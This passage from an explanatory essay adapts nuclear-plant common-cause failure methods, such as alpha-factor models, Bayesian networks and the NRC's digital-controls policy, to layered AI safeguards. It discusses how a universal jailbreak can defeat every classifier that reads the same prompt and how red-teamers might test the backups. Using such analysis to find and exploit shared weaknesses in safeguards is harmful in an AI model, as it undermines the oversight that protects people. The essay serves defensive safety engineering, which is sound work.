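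The partial alpha-factor model counts only the causes that a particular set of parts has in common. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, illustrate it with three pumps:

| Cause of pump failures | Share of all failures | Chance that it disables both pumps in a pair | Contribution to α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation procedure | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
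| Maintenance staff | 35% | 3% | 1.05% |
| Environment | 50% | 5.7% | 2.85% |

Two pumps that shared a maintenance team, a room and an installation procedure would have an α₂ of 4%. The first and second pumps share a maintenance team and a room, so their α₂ is 3.9%. The first and third share only an installation procedure, so theirs is 0.1%. A pump can belong to a separate group for each thing it shares. The same method would work for the activation probe described earlier, which shares a model with refusal training and training examples with a classifier. But the method assumes that all parts in a group fail equally often, and layers of safeguards rarely do.

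A Bayesian network drops that assumption. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to the events they make more likely, and each arrow has a probability. Kelly and colleagues drew one for two diesel generators and nine causes. A full table for each generator would need 512 entries, one for every combination of causes. They assumed instead that each cause acts separately, which reduces the table to one entry per cause plus one for everything else. With illustrative figures, the probability that the second generator failed after the first had failed was 0.95% if the cause was a design error and 0.68% if it was an accidental action. The ordinary method gave only two possible values, 3% or 0.49%, depending on whether the analyst thought the cause could spread. But the 3% assumed that all nine causes were present at once, so the comparison probably exaggerates the error in ordinary practice.

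O'Connor and Mosleh, in *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause*, use three numbers for each cause in such a network:

- the probability that the cause is present;
- each part's fragility, which is the probability that it fails when the cause is present;
- the coupling strength, which is the probability that a cause present at one part is also present at the others.

Plant records give only two relationships among the three numbers. A part's failure rate from a cause is its fragility times the probability of the cause, and the fraction of those failures that are shared is its fragility times the coupling strength. So analysts have to get one of the three numbers from judgment or another model.

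For AI safeguards, the problem is reversed. Testers can measure fragility directly by running a known attack against each layer, and the coupling strength is close to 1 for layers that read the same prompt. But nobody knows the probability that an attack is live. In the invented example, that probability is 2.4%, the fragility of the three prompt-reading layers is 100%, and that of the account check is 20%. Fragilities measured with known attacks may not hold for a new kind of attack.

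In *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (2021), Ma, Knudsen and colleagues recommended the partial alpha-factor model for the NRC's plant models. They judged Bayesian networks impractical because of the software, the data and the complexity of a whole plant. Even the simpler model would have sparse data, because the records held 434 shared failures spread over 16 causes and 11 coupling factors. Only 25 of those failures involved emergency diesel generators. The complexity objection is much weaker for safeguards, since a company with six layers could draw its network on one page.

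### Assuming that the shared failure happens

Regulators of digital reactor controls took a different approach because they didn't think they could estimate the probability at all. As in the reactor shutdown system described earlier, redundant channels may run the same software, so one fault could disable them all when the plant needs to shut down.

A long record without failures doesn't rule out a common-cause failure. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei in June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time at touchdown. The crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped the plane with the manual brakes about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had flown more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a failure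 of this kind, which justified a very low failure probability.

Under the NRC's 1993 policy, applicants had to assume that kind of failure. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (Dorman, 2022), a request to the agency's commissioners to change the policy, describes the requirements. Applicants had to analyze each postulated shared failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. They could use realistic ("best-estimate") assumptions instead of the usual pessimistic ones. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of doing the same job, or a different job that would also protect the plant. The diverse means didn't have to meet the standards for safety equipment, but the applicant had to show that it was unlikely to fail from the same cause. Operators also needed separate displays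 and controls in the main control room to start critical safety functions by hand.

Dorman's staff wanted applicants to be able to use risk estimates as well, and the commissioners approved the request, with edits, on May 25, 2023. The revised policy, sent to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023), requires an applicant to show that each postulated failure "can be reasonably prevented or mitigated or is not risk significant". If the applicant can't show this for a failure, the plant must have a diverse means of handling it. The policy also lets applicants propose an alternative to the manual controls if the plant would be about as safe without them.

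This was a limited step toward using probabilities. Dorman wrote that there was still too little experience to estimate confidently how often digital systems suffer shared failures. The staff therefore expected applicants to use bounding values, which are deliberately high, and to show that the added risk would be acceptable even at those values. For the most safety-significant equipment, the staff would not approve an argument that better design had made the shared failure less likely. An AI company makes a similar argument when it says that improved training has made universal jailbreaks rare.

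To apply the method to safeguards, a company would assume that a universal attack defeats every layer that reads the prompt. For each harm it worries about, such as biological weapons or attacks on power grids, it would then show what would still prevent or limit that harm. In the example, only the account check remains, and it lets through 20%. That might be tolerable for phishing emails but would be much too high for a weapon. A second measure that doesn't read the prompt, such as giving the most dangerous capabilities only to verified customers, would reduce the figure to 2% if it missed 10% independently of the account check.

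The diverse means can also do a different job, such as limiting how much one account can extract in a day. Such a limit doesn't recognize harmful text, but it slows an operation that needs hundreds of answers. The nearest equivalent to manual controls is a staff member who can switch off one capability without waiting for a classifier to raise an alarm. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a company can do this for a whole model, though with considerable disruption to its customers.

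The result depends on which failures the company assumes, since almost any design will pass if only one classifier fails and none will if everything does. The NRC's test, a documented reason to think that the backup doesn't share the fault, is a sensible way to set that limit for software that nobody is attacking. It works less well for safeguards, because an attacker who has beaten the classifiers will turn to the account check next, whereas nobody on the A330 was trying to disable the manual brakes. Even the near-independence of Yang's rules and AI judges would be weak evidence, since it came from a fixed list of actions. The company would need testers who already have a working jailbreak and then try to defeat the backup.

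### After one layer turns out to be broken

The NRC, like the risk software described earlier, raises the probability of a shared failure once one part has failed. To grade a lapse at a plant, it uses formulas that NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination* gives for two identical parts, either of which is enough. Before anything has failed, the probability that both fail is

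(α₁Q)² + α₂Q.

After one has failed from a cause that the other could share, it is

α₁Q + α₂.

With an invented Q of 1% and α₂ of 2%, the probability rises from 0.03% to 3%. If the analyst decided the cause could not spread, it would rise only to 1%. Plant operators therefore work hard to show that a failure was a one-off, often by testing the other parts.

The NRC gives no credit for such tests. In one case, a generator failed to start because paint had stuck its fuel linkage. Nobody had recently painted the other generator, but the agency still raised the probability of a shared failure, because staff had not checked the first generator after working on it and could have made the same mistake with either one. The agency also argues that if analysts credited everything that went right, every event that stopped short of core damage would have a risk of zero.

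In the same report, the agency concedes that the adjusted figure can be too high or too low, because the alpha factors mix many causes. It defends the practice because leaving the probability unchanged would always understate the lapse's seriousness. The NRC also raises the probability only for redundant parts in the same system, although poor maintenance can affect others. O'Connor and Mosleh's network can model a cause that affects different kinds of equipment. In their cooling system of two generators and three pumps, one pump's failure raised the probability of losing the whole system from 0.02% to 3.8%. The probability rose to 5.3% if maintenance staff were to blame, because they also worked on both generators, but only to 1.4% if the installation procedure was at fault.

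The same reasoning applies when a request gets past one layer of an AI system. In the discovery-and-repair example, learning that the first layer missed a request raises the chance that a universal attack is live from 2.4% to 20%. The chance that the request also gets past the other two layers is then about 21%, compared with 1% under the product rule.

Whether to credit a successful test of the other layers depends on the question being asked. A team deciding whether to shut down a service tonight needs to know whether this attack works, so it should run the attack against the other layers and rely on the result. A reviewer judging how serious the weakness was should stay closer to the NRC's position, because layers that block one prompt may still share the underlying weakness.

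### What each method needs and leaves out

| Method | Data it needs | What it leaves out | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and repair | How often people find universal attacks, how long they stay live, how many attackers have them | Attacks that finders keep secret; differences among layers | Staffing a response team; estimating harm over a year |
| Attack as a cause | Each layer's miss rate against each kind of attack, and how often each kind is live | Kinds of attack nobody has thought of | Choosing which layer to add |
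| Assumed failure | Evidence that the backup doesn't share the weakness | How likely the failure is, and so whether the backup is worth its cost | Deciding whether to release a model; setting a minimum standard |

The methods can favor different purchases. In the invented example, hiring a response team to halve the repair time would cut the average joint miss rate from 2.5% to 1.3%, while a fourth classifier would barely change it. A company choosing between the two on averages alone would hire the team. If it assumed that an attack was live, neither would help, because the joint miss rate would stay at 100%, and the company would buy the account check instead. The account check also gives the lowest average, 0.5%, but it would not if it missed 60% of the people who hold a universal attack.

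The average suits harms that add up, such as fraud. If a single success would be catastrophic and the attacker can choose when to strike, the figure for periods when a universal attack is live matters more. The discovery rate is then mainly useful for estimating how long a company has to prepare.

A regulator reviewing a model before release has another reason to prefer the assumed failure. A discovery rate would come from the company's own searches, and an outsider could check it only by repeating them at great expense. But they could check the backup in a few weeks by switching off every layer that reads the prompt and trying to get past whatever is left.
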